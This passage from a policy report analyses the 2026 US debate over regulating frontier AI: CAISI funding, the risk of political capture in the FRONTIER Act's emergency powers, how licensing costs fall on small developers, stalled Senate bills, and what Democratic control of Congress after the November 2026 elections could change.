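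The shortage of experts is partly due to a lack of money. The June draft included $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's 2026 budget, and higher pay would help the office compete with developers for staff. Microsoft suggests that governments build on industry's methods "while retaining authority over requirements". This is sensible if officials know enough to reject a poor method, which the FAA did not always manage to do with Boeing.

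Politicians can capture a government agency, as companies can. CAISI's informal reporting to the White House has already raised this worry, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, who could use it even if the under secretary disagreed. A secretary might suspend a model made by a company the president disliked, or ignore a danger at one that supported him.

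The bill guards better against abusive orders than against an abusive failure to act. The secretary must tell Congress about an emergency order within three days and publish reasons for a final order, and the developer can challenge a final order in court. But the bill gives nobody a way to challenge a decision to leave a dangerous model alone. Defenders of a public regulator can reply that Congress can at least question the secretary and change the law, while it has much less control over a company's safety committee. Resident examiners with a duty to report serious dangers to Congress would make it harder for the secretary to do nothing.

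Licensing can also protect large firms from competition. If a full assessment costs $20 million a year, a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would pay 0.6% of its annual AI budget, while one that spends $1 billion over the same period would pay 6%. The FRONTIER Act's tiers address this reasonably well, since only very large developers need a licensed verifier and nobody needs permission to release a model. Amodei's plan would be harder on small companies if every model had to wait for approval, but an agency could exempt any model clearly less capable than those it had already cleared.

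### The Senate and the November elections

Some senators wanted stronger powers than the House bill offers. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 that would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the bill would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they complied with the programme.

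In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that included a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

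On 29 September, the day Trump signed his agreement with the six companies, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to fast-track a bill requiring reviews of advanced models. A Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). It was one of two AI safety bills that Republicans kept off the fast track that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A single senator can block a fast-tracked bill, so the defeat does not show that a majority opposed it.

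The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. In October she released principles for AI legislation that include a role for federal testing, as Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Two days after the election, the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

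Democrats can now decide which bills reach a vote, and they may demand weaker preemption than Obernolte wanted. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can also veto a bill, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

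Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Even before Congress agrees on a federal standard, the new committee chairs could subpoena developers' test results and the White House's unpublished testing framework to obtain some of the evidence the standard would need.
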